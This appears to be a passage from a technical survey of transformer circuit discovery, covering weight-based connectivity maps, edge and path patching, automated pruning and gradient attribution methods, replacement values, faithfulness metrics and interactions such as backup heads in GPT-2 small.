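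Large weights are sometimes helpful, as in a feature that responds to Chinese text and has its largest output weights on pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest output weights on Arabic-script tokens, and those weights are ineffective and harmful. Across the model, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size.

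Large weights can also cancel each other, so a map that shows each connection separately can make an input look more important than it is. One feature becomes active at new lines in computer code, yet its largest positive direct inputs come from particular positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount, so position has little effect on when the feature is active. The important direct inputs turned out to be negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding to those tokens.

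Much of the expanded model seems to be interference. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85% raises it by about 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by their size works much worse. Even after the 70% are removed, about 100 million virtual weights remain, far more than the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues measured a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights over a billion tokens, 47.6% were helpful on average. Most of these helped very little, and an estimated 2.4% of all virtual weights would be enough to keep 90% of the total benefit, if removing many weights at once had no further effects.

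Removing interference therefore makes the map somewhat cleaner but doesn't reduce it to a small circuit. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because the map uses tokens and features as its units, and that the same model might look much sparser in other units.

We don't know how far this applies to the map of attention heads, because Turner and colleagues studied a single tiny layer, and a coupling between two whole heads combines many virtual weights. But the problem also occurs in at least one commercial model. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same research group found that many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

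### From a map to a circuit

Like a map of synapses, a weight map gives its firmest evidence about which direct connections are weak or absent. Leaving normalisation aside, if the virtual weights from one component to a later one are close to zero, any direct effect must be small unless the earlier component is very active.

A strong coupling in the weights shows only that two components could communicate. Wang says that the map charts "potential connectivity, not traffic", and that measuring traffic requires running the model. The worm's connectome has the same limitation.

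However, the connections a transformer uses can differ only to a limited extent from those mapped from its weights. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard transformer can only switch whole heads on and off at a given token. A head switches itself off by attending to a "sink", a token from which it copies almost nothing. The model cannot disconnect one pair of heads while both continue to communicate with others.

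Suppose a text requires writer A to send information to reader B, and writer C to send information to reader D. If all four heads are active and the virtual weights between them are not zero, A also reaches D and C also reaches B, whether or not that is useful. Xiao and colleagues describe the two circuits as interfering. A neuromodulator in the crab's ganglion, by contrast, can silence one of a neuron's synapses and leave the others working. So researchers who know which heads are active at a token can use the weight map to list every direct connection between those heads, but the map does not show the size or content of the signals.

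Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tested how well weights predict the size of an effective connection in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). They asked four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for a little over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers moved these neurons' activity in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer. They then measured how this changed the contributions of 81 later units, which included MLP neurons and single directions within attention heads.

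They then compared the strength of each response with the cosine between the direction the neuron writes and the directions the later unit reads. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Units that were better aligned in the weights tended to respond more strongly, and alignment predicted response strength better than synapse counts did in the worm.

But the alignment measure has no sign, so among the 68 units with a reliable response, it could not distinguish the 52 that worked against the neurons' signal from the 16 that reinforced it. It also correlated with each unit's ordinary effect on the answer about as strongly as with the response, so it may partly pick out units that matter for the task anyway. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and the correlation might be weaker for a random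 sample. They conclude only that the weights predict a connection's relative strength. They had to change a component's activity and observe the output to learn whether the component supported or opposed an answer.

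## Finding a circuit by intervening on edges and paths

Killing one of the worm's neurons removes its signal from every cell it contacts, and switching off an attention head removes its output from the input to every later component. Testing whether one component directly affects another requires a narrower intervention. Transformer components have no dedicated connection that researchers could cut, but researchers can change the earlier component's term in the sum that the later one receives, without changing it for any other component.

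### Testing one edge

The usual test compares two inputs. The clean input elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted input resembles it but lacks the information under study. For the clean input "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the corrupted input might use three different names, so that no name is repeated and no answer stands out. To test the edge from a writer $u$ to a reader $v$, researchers take these steps:

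1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save what $u$ adds to the stream.
2. Run the model on the clean input as far as $v$, and copy the stream that $v$ is about to read.
3. Subtract from the copy what $u$ added on the clean input, and add what it added on the corrupted input.
4. Compute $v$'s output from the altered copy, while all other readers use the original stream.
5. Run the rest of the model normally and measure how much the final output has changed.

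They repeat this over many pairs of inputs and average the results. To patch many edges in one run, Żukowska and colleagues write the input to $v$ as

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\right],$$

where $r_u(x)$ is what $u$ writes on the clean input, $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is what it writes on the corrupted one, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside it.

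The earlier example with two writers shows how removing an edge differs from removing a component. The stream was $(2.6, 0.8, 0)$, of which $w_2$ had contributed $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. If we replace only $w_2$'s contribution to $r_1$ with zero, the private copy for $r_1$ becomes $(2, 0, 0)$. The input to $r_1$ falls from 2.6 to 2.0, and $r_2$ still receives 0.8 from the original stream. If we remove $w_2$ altogether, the stream itself becomes $(2, 0, 0)$, so the input to $r_1$ again falls to 2.0, but $r_2$ now receives 0.

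After the edge intervention, two components that read the residual stream at the same position and layer receive different versions of it, which never happens in an ordinary run. The test therefore measures how the model behaves in a state it can't reach without intervention.

The model has to normalise the private copy again after the intervention. With the RMSNorm used earlier, $r_1$ received 1.66 before the intervention and receives $2 / 1.15 = 1.73$ afterwards, so removing a positive contribution slightly increased its input. This is one reason the virtual weight alone doesn't predict the result of an edge test, although the effect is large here because the stream has only three dimensions and two writers.

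### Nodes, edges and paths

A node intervention patches a component's output for all the components that read it, so it measures the component's effect through every route to the model's output. An edge intervention changes only what one component receives from another, but the resulting change in the receiving component's output can spread to everything downstream. A path intervention lets the change travel from the input to the output only through a specified chain of components.

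Path interventions are the most precise, but there are far too many paths to test them all. GPT-2 small has 28,512 edges between attention heads, counting a reader's query, key and value inputs separately. Including the MLPs, the embedding and the output brings the total to roughly 32,000, the figure in *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automated circuit search. A path through the heads has 13 options at each of the 12 layers, since it can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer. With attention patterns held fixed and MLPs ignored, that makes

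$$13^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$$

paths. At a thousand tests a second, someone could test all the edges between heads in half a minute, but the paths would take over 700 years. And these paths use only the value edges, a third of the 28,512, because fixed attention patterns leave no room for changes to queries and keys.

Most researchers therefore search for edges, but a set of edges includes every path that can be built from it. Suppose A and B both write to M, and C and D both read from M. The model might use only the paths A→M→C and B→M→D. This could happen if M passes on the two signals in different directions, and C reads only A's signal while D reads only B's. The four edges in these two paths also form A→M→D and B→M→C, so a circuit defined by its edges can't exclude those paths.

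To separate the paths, we can make two copies of M. The copy that feeds C gets A's clean output and B's corrupted output, and the copy that feeds D gets the reverse. If the behaviour persists, the two intended paths are enough to produce it.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, apply this to a whole network by unfolding its graph into a tree. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that both add to a residual stream computes

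$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own label yields

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

We test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$ by setting $x_3$ to the corrupted input and the other three to the clean one. Patching the whole of $f_0$ would also corrupt $x_1$. In a network this small, the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ lies on only one path, so an edge test would give the same answer. In a deeper network, many paths share each edge, and the tree gives each path its own copy of the input. The number of copies grows exponentially with depth, but the calculation stays manageable if all the unimportant paths use the same corrupted input, because we can then compute each repeated branch just once.

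Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, which holds that an induction head gets its queries and values directly from the token embeddings and its keys from the previous-token head. They used random text to corrupt every other path into the model's two induction heads, then compared the loss on each token with the original model's. The standard account scored 28.2%, on a scale where 100% means the same loss on every token and 0% means a match no better than corrupting everything that passes through the two heads.

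They then added paths to the hypothesis. Some first-layer heads attend to their own position and pass on a transformed version of the current token, and including these raised the score to 48.6%. Letting the induction heads match the last few tokens instead of just one raised it to 55.2%. One head also copied earlier words that were likely to recur, regardless of what followed them the first time, and adding the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. The two-head mechanism is real, as the weights had already indicated, but by this strict measure it accounts for little more than a quarter of what the induction heads do on ordinary web text.

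### The circuit for the repeated name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence that contains two names with the one that isn't repeated. They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. GPT-2 small had an average difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

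"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output. It first patched each head's direct path to the output at the last token, using sentences with three unrelated names as the corrupted inputs. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and these turned out to be the mover heads. Patching heads 10.7 or 11.10 increased it, so those two heads normally work against the correct answer. The paper then patched paths into the mover heads' queries and found the four inhibition heads. Tracing the inhibition heads' values led to heads that detect repeated names, some of which are induction heads. Tracing the induction heads' keys led to two previous-token heads.

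Each of these tests ran the model four times. The first two runs recorded its activity on the clean and corrupted inputs. In the third, Wang and colleagues replaced the sending head's output with its corrupted value, froze all other heads at their clean outputs, and recorded the resulting input to the receiving head. In the fourth, they gave the receiving head that input and let everything after it run normally. Freezing the other heads blocked indirect routes through them. But the MLPs and normalisation steps were recomputed, so a signal could pass through several MLPs and still count as direct. Whether an effect counts as direct therefore depends on which components the researchers choose as nodes.

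The resulting circuit has 26 heads, each included only at certain token positions, so it uses just 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and position. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages, the logit difference fell by 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But they left every MLP in place, and GPT-2 small can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first are removed. The 87% therefore depends on components that the circuit doesn't explain.

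A smaller circuit, without the heads that oppose the answer or the backup heads that can take over from the movers, was about as faithful. Both circuits failed a harder test, in which the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For the 26-head circuit, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

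### Pruning edges automatically

Tracing a circuit this way takes a lot of judgement and repetition. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph $G$ and visits the components from the output back to the input. At each one, it patches the incoming edges one at a time. Let $H$ be the graph that remains at some point and $e$ the edge under test. ACDC removes the edge for good if

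$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the pruned model's output probabilities are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test case for ACDC was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. For comparison, the hand-built circuit for the two-name task has 1,041 edges when written in the same form.

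ACDC is greedy, so it never reconsiders an edge it has removed. If two edges carry the same information, it may remove whichever it tests first and keep the other. Conmy and colleagues saw one case where the order of testing changed their results. The algorithm is also slow because it runs the model separately for each edge. Żukowska and colleagues made it practical for image models by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input node. This divides the number of edges by roughly the number of heads per layer, but the circuit no longer shows which head in the layer reads a signal.

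### Estimating edges from gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effect of patching every edge at once. If $M$ is the measure of performance, a first-order approximation to the effect of patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\Delta M_{uv} \approx \big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}.$$

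The first factor depends only on the writer and the second only on the reader. GPT-2 small has 157 writers and 445 separate reader inputs, so 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all of its roughly 32,000 edges. Two forward passes supply the differences, and one backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, supplies the gradients. Researchers then rank the edges by the size of their scores and keep as many as they want. This method is edge attribution patching (EAP).

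A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, but patching can make a large one. Suppose $r_1$ in the two-writer example is a neuron that outputs 0 until its input exceeds 2.5 and then outputs the excess. On the clean input it receives 2.6 and outputs 0.1. Removing $w_2$'s contribution lowers the input to 2.0, so the output falls by 0.1. But the gradient at 2.6 is 1, so EAP predicts a fall of 0.6, six times the actual fall.

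Syed and colleagues compared EAP with actual patching in a small model that completes code documentation. The scores matched poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and EAP overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. Yet EAP recovered hand-built circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, since a ranking can be useful even when the scores are wrong. The hand-built circuits were also an imperfect standard, because they probably left out some edges and included others that don't matter.

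EAP also can't use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as ACDC does. The divergence between the full model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so at the clean input all its gradients are zero and every edge gets the same score.

A later variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the example, $r_1$'s gradient is 0 from 2.0 to 2.5 and 1 from 2.5 to 2.6, so its average is one sixth. Multiplying this average by the change of 0.6 gives the correct 0.1. In a real model the correction is approximate, because EAP-IG gradually changes the whole input rather than the single edge. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the difference between the two runs but replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution as it passes back from layer to layer.

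### Learning which edges to keep

A third approach chooses the edges by training. During the search, each $i_{uv}$ in the formula for the patched input can take any value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts these values to keep the output close to the full model's, with a penalty for keeping edges. The method then rounds each value to 0 or 1. The model's own weights don't change.

Training adjusts all the mask values together, so it can account for interactions between edges, which a single gradient score does not capture. According to Barez and colleagues, learned masks usually give sparser circuits than patching or gradient scores, but the circuit can depend on the random seed and settings such as the learning rate. *MechRL* replaces the separate search for each task with one pruning policy, trained by reinforcement learning on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. The policy also found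 a faithful circuit for a behaviour it was not trained on.

### The replacement value

Every method so far needs something to put in place of the signal it removes. Suppose $w_2$ has an activation of 1 on the clean input, 0.9 on average and 3 on some corrupted input. Its virtual weight to $r_1$ is 0.6, so the choice of replacement determines the result:

| Replacement | $w_2$'s contribution to $r_1$ | Total input to $r_1$ | Change |
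|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0.54 | 2.54 | −0.06 |
| Corrupted input | 1.8 | 3.8 | +1.2 |

The same edge looks important, negligible, or even more important with the opposite sign.

Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with an average rather than with zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so removing it can disrupt them even if the head contributes no information about the names. Zeros also gave noisy results. But an average keeps whatever is the same in all the inputs averaged. Every sentence in the two-name task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the signal that a name is repeated. To remove that signal while preserving the grammar, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template.

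Replacing activity with its average can also remove too little. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes a search for circuits in a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. For addition and multiplication, patching with averages produced circuits with no components, presumably because the average activity was enough to make the model output those operations.

Conmy and colleagues preferred to take replacement signals from another input, because these are closer to signals that the model really produces. But zeros worked better when they tested ACDC on two tiny transformers. A compiler had built these transformers to carry out specific algorithms, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with signals from corrupted inputs.

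Choosing the corrupted input carefully can make the test more specific. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the phrase "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the head a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. These heads probably help detect that a number came before the hyphen, but not which one, so they belong in a circuit for predicting that some number comes next rather than one for choosing the number.

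Wang and colleagues used the same method to separate two signals in the inhibition heads, and found that the signal about the repeated name's position matters more than the signal about the name itself. When they patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the repeated name but reversed the position signal, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name.

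*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define such an intervention:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to patch nodes, edges or longer branches
- what value to use
- which token positions to patch
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it

It compares several well-known circuit studies and finds that no two match on all of these. Faithfulness scores of 87% from two studies may therefore come from quite different tests.

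### Measuring faithfulness

Wang and colleagues compared the circuit's logit difference directly with the full model's. Many later studies use a normalised score,

$$F(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(G) - M(\varnothing)},$$

where $M(G)$ is the full model's performance, $M(C)$ is the performance with every edge outside the circuit patched, and $M(\varnothing)$ is the performance with every edge patched. Barez and colleagues point out that the score becomes unstable if the full and corrupted models perform almost equally well, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also go above 1 or below 0. A circuit that leaves out heads working against the answer can outperform the full model, for example.

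A large denominator can also mislead. If the measure is loss and the model is usually confident and correct, corrupting the input makes the loss very large. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that even a poor circuit then scores close to 100%, because it only has to do much better than a model given the wrong input.

Averaging the loss over a text can also hide a circuit's errors. One text in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' induction experiment mentions "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". After the second "Newport", the full model predicts "Folk" because of induction. The incomplete circuit is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz". Such accidental improvements can cancel real failures, so the circuit's average loss may match the full model's even though its individual predictions don't. The researchers avoid this by taking the absolute difference between the circuit and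 the model on each token before averaging.

The measure also affects which edges a search keeps. In the two-name task, removing a head that opposes the correct answer increases the logit difference, so a search designed to keep that difference high can discard the head. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, ACDC did not recover any of these heads using this measure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises any departure from the full model's output, even one that favours the correct answer, but ACDC recovered the heads with it only at very low thresholds.

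*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether the more faithful of two circuits also performs better on inputs not used in the search. Each pair consists of circuits of equal size, found by the same method for the same task. In one set of comparisons, with replacements taken from other inputs and divergence as the measure, the more faithful circuit was the worse one in 13.2% of pairs for a learned edge mask, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. The more faithful circuit was therefore usually better, but there were enough exceptions that a small difference in faithfulness is weak evidence. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that automated searches often try many candidates on the same sample of inputs, so the best score may partly reflect luck. It proposes tests that stay valid however many times researchers look at the results.

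### Benchmarks and larger circuits

For several years, researchers mostly judged search methods by how well they recovered a few hand-built circuits in small models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) replaced this with a benchmark of four tasks and five models that needs no reference circuit. Each method supplies either circuits of many sizes or a ranking of the components or edges. The benchmark scores each method by its curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method does well if its small circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Methods using gradient scores or learned masks did best.

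Methods have kept improving on this measure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams in a competition based on the benchmark gained most by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG had the best average among the benchmark's published results. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that a method that learns its scores had taken first place on the official leaderboard by September 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that RelP also works well for edges in Llama 3.1. All these rankings are based on faithfulness, so its faults affect them too.

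Researchers now apply the same searches to models with several billion parameters. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG on Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B to study how these models distinguish living things from objects. It tried circuits of increasing size, starting at 30 edges, and chose the smallest that reached 85% faithfulness. The 85% cut-off is a convention, and a different one would have given circuits of different sizes.

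More complex behaviour can need much larger circuits. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) studied how a chat model refuses requests. A direct search from input to output needed 21,605 edges to reach 86.5% faithfulness. Searching separately before and after layer 15 and joining the two circuits reached 85.6% with 10,699 edges, which is still far too many to read as a diagram. A direct circuit of that size reached only 71.1%, slightly less than one with 2,000 fewer edges.

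A low score can also come from a poor search. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find circuits for the two-name task in GPT-2, keeping 5% of the edges. A circuit found on sentences where the repeated name came second scored −0.12 on those sentences. On sentences where the repeated name came first, it scored 0.20, while the circuit found on those sentences scored 0.12. If the search had found the mechanism for each kind of sentence, we would expect each circuit to do best on its own kind. Two different circuits need not mean two mechanisms, as with the circuits for rare and common tokens.

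The search method can affect which components a circuit contains more than the task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between their component-level circuits as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

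## How path-based circuits cope when many components share a channel

Two searches can return different circuits even when every measurement is accurate, because the effects of edges are not always additive. A component receives the sum of earlier components' contributions but usually processes it nonlinearly, so the effect of removing one contribution depends on which others remain.

In the two-writer example, $r_1$ receives 2 from $w_1$ and 0.6 from $w_2$. Suppose $r_1$ is a neuron that outputs 1 when its input is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. We remove an edge by setting its contribution to zero, and the table shows how much $r_1$'s output falls.

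| Threshold | Remove $w_1$'s edge | Remove $w_2$'s edge | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The last column is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, which is how *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction between two edges. At 2.5, $r_1$ needs both contributions, so removing either edge stops it, and the single effects add up to twice the joint effect. At 0.5, either contribution is enough, so removing one edge alone has no effect, but removing both stops the neuron. The writers' activity and the virtual weights are the same in all three rows.

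*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the case at 2.5 an AND gate and the case at 0.5 an OR gate. If $r_1$ had no threshold and passed its input on unchanged, the effects would be 2, 0.6 and 2.6, and the first two add up exactly to the third. The paper calls this an ADDER gate.

### What greedy pruning keeps

ACDC handles the AND gate well. It keeps both edges because removing either one stops $r_1$ from firing. With the OR gate, the result depends on which edge ACDC tests first. If it starts by removing $w_1$'s edge, $r_1$ keeps firing, so ACDC deletes that edge permanently. Removing $w_2$'s edge would now stop $r_1$ from firing, so ACDC keeps it. The finished circuit includes $w_2$'s contribution of 0.6 but omits $w_1$'s contribution of 2. Gradient scores can miss both edges, because a small change to either contribution has no effect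 on a neuron well above its threshold.

Researchers often call a circuit minimal if removing any of its edges would break it. By that standard, $w_1$'s edge alone is a minimal circuit for the OR gate, and so is $w_2$'s, even though the full model still works if only one of them is removed. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that the smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of each AND and ADDER gate but only one edge of each OR gate, which can be any of that gate's edges. A model with ten two-edge OR gates therefore has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small and equally faithful circuits. Each edge in a minimal circuit is necessary once everything outside the circuit has been removed, but it may not be necessary in the full model.

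The smallest set of edges that reproduces a behaviour can differ from the smallest set whose removal stops it, even in the same model. Cutting one input edge disables an AND gate, but disabling an OR gate requires cutting all of its input edges.

In GPT-2, the circuit that ACDC finds depends on the order in which it tests the heads. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC repeatedly on the two-name task with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to prefer one order over another.

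### Interactions in the two-name circuit

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces these interactions to the residual stream. When we patch a component, the stream still carries all the other signals past it to later layers, where nonlinear steps combine them with the patched signal. The measured effect therefore depends on whether we corrupt the component in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted run.

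Suppose both writers in the example are silent on the corrupted input. With a threshold of 2.5, corrupting $w_1$'s contribution in the clean run stops $r_1$ from firing, but restoring it in the corrupted run has no effect, because the resulting input of 2 is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, corrupting the contribution has no effect, but restoring it makes $r_1$ fire.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues took both measurements for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts for the two-name task. Restoring mover head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.29, which put it twelfth. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads showed the opposite pattern. Restoring any one of them did almost nothing, because the rest of its chain was still corrupted, but all nine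 were in the top 26 when ranked by the effect of corrupting them.

Whole groups of heads also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is corrupted, so even the sign of their effect depends on the state of the circuit.

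The interaction between a component and the rest of the model is the difference between the two measurements. If the rest of the model is smooth enough, it equals

$$\delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later computation. Interactions therefore vanish if that computation is linear over the relevant range, and they tend to be small if the two inputs are alike. When the corrupted prompt merely swapped the two names, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51.

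Choosing similar inputs makes the effects easier to add up but can hide part of the mechanism. For example, swapping the names still leaves one name repeated, so corrupting the heads that detect repetition has little effect. When heads were corrupted this way, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26.

Compiled transformers, which some researchers use to check search methods, mostly avoid this problem. The compiler gives each variable its own subspace, which is why Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found no measurable interaction in 99 of 129 compiled programs. ACDC's success on two such models is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a trained model.

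### Measuring components together

Testing every set of edges would reveal all the interactions, but even 20 edges form more than a million sets, so practical methods test only some of them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues run each search twice, once by corrupting edges in a clean run and once by restoring them in a corrupted run. They assign an edge to an AND gate if only the corrupting search finds it, to an OR gate if only the restoring search finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. The two searches have to produce circuits of about the same size, or the method mislabels some ADDER edges.

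On the two-name task, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions, as expected if OR gates contain backups. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing an ordinary one with the same number of edges, and repeated searches agreed more closely with each other. Faithfulness was about the same, so the researchers consider the benefit mainly theoretical.

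Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backup heads directly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing GPT-2 small's three mover heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the movers together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much each one's effect increases when the movers are removed.

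This measure ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. Removing three other heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, so the method does more than detect a weakened model. But it works only if the researcher already knows which heads are primary.

The two studies' results also conflict for some of the backups. In Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues' experiments, three of the four backups that most resemble mover heads had about the same effect whether or not the movers were corrupted. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero instead of taking them from another prompt, so which heads count as backups may depend on the replacement value.

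*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) presents JuntaLearner, a method that doesn't require a known circuit. It draws sets of heads, patches all the heads in a set together, and makes heads from high-scoring sets more likely to appear in later draws. The sets start large, to expose joint effects, and shrink as training proceeds. The method can also hold later heads at their normal values so that they cannot compensate for the patched ones. This raised the effect of GPT-2's mover heads from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered that of the backup heads from 0.74 to 0.60.

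They tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each ranking of heads by how much damage removing its top heads did. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65, compared with 0.51 for the better version of EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient method. But exact patching of one head at a time scored 0.64, so most of the improvement over gradients did not require testing heads in sets. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task, it took about 15 minutes for Llama, while exact patching took 97.

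We can also change the unit. If we treat $w_1$ and $w_2$ as one group, removing it has an effect of 1 at every threshold in the table. The 30-head community found from GPT-2 small's weights is such a group. The unit can also be a subspace, as when Merullo and colleagues moved the inhibition signal along its channel. Patching the subspace then measures how the signal affects the reader, regardless of which heads wrote it.

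Neither choice shows how much each writer contributed, and for an AND gate there may be no sensible way to divide the credit between its inputs. Groups can also interact with one another, as the 26 heads and the other 118 do.

### Why a transformer cannot rewire its heads

Sharing a channel also limits which connections a model can use at a given moment, since a standard transformer can switch off whole heads but not single pairs. To work out the consequences, Xiao and colleagues treat each head as one writer, its output, and three readers, its query, key and value inputs. At a given token, the earlier heads contribute

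$$u_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, o_i\, \bar{C}_{ij}$$

to reader $R_j$, where $o_i$ is the output of writer $W_i$, $\bar{C}_{ij}$ is the matrix of virtual weights between them, and $c_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection at that token. In a standard transformer, normalisation scales every writer's contribution by the same factor, and each head is either on or almost off. The connection strengths therefore have the form

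$$c_{ij} = g_i\, g'_j,$$

with one factor for the writer and one for the reader. Xiao and colleagues call such an architecture node-gated.

Suppose that, at some token, $R_1$ should receive only $W_1$, and $R_3$ only $W_3$. The model can switch off $W_2$ and $R_2$. The two wanted connections have strengths $g_1 g'_1$ and $g_3 g'_3$, so all four factors must be nonzero. But then $g_1 g'_3$ and $g_3 g'_1$ are nonzero too, which opens the connections from $W_1$ to $R_3$ and from $W_3$ to $R_1$.

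When all four heads use the same one-dimensional channel, with virtual weights of 1, their signals interfere. If $W_1$ writes 2 for $R_1$ and $W_3$ writes 5 for $R_3$, both readers receive 7, and neither can recover the number meant for it. Using orthogonal directions for the two pairs removes this interference, so $R_1$ receives 2 and $R_3$ receives 5. But the virtual weight from $W_3$ to $R_1$ is then zero, so these two heads cannot communicate directly on another text that requires it.

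Extra heads can solve the problem, but a model needs four per reader to let each of two readers independently receive input from any of six writers. Four heads form exactly six pairs, so the model can connect each writer to a different pair. Whichever two writers are on, at least one head then receives input from the intended writer but not the other, and the model switches on only that head.

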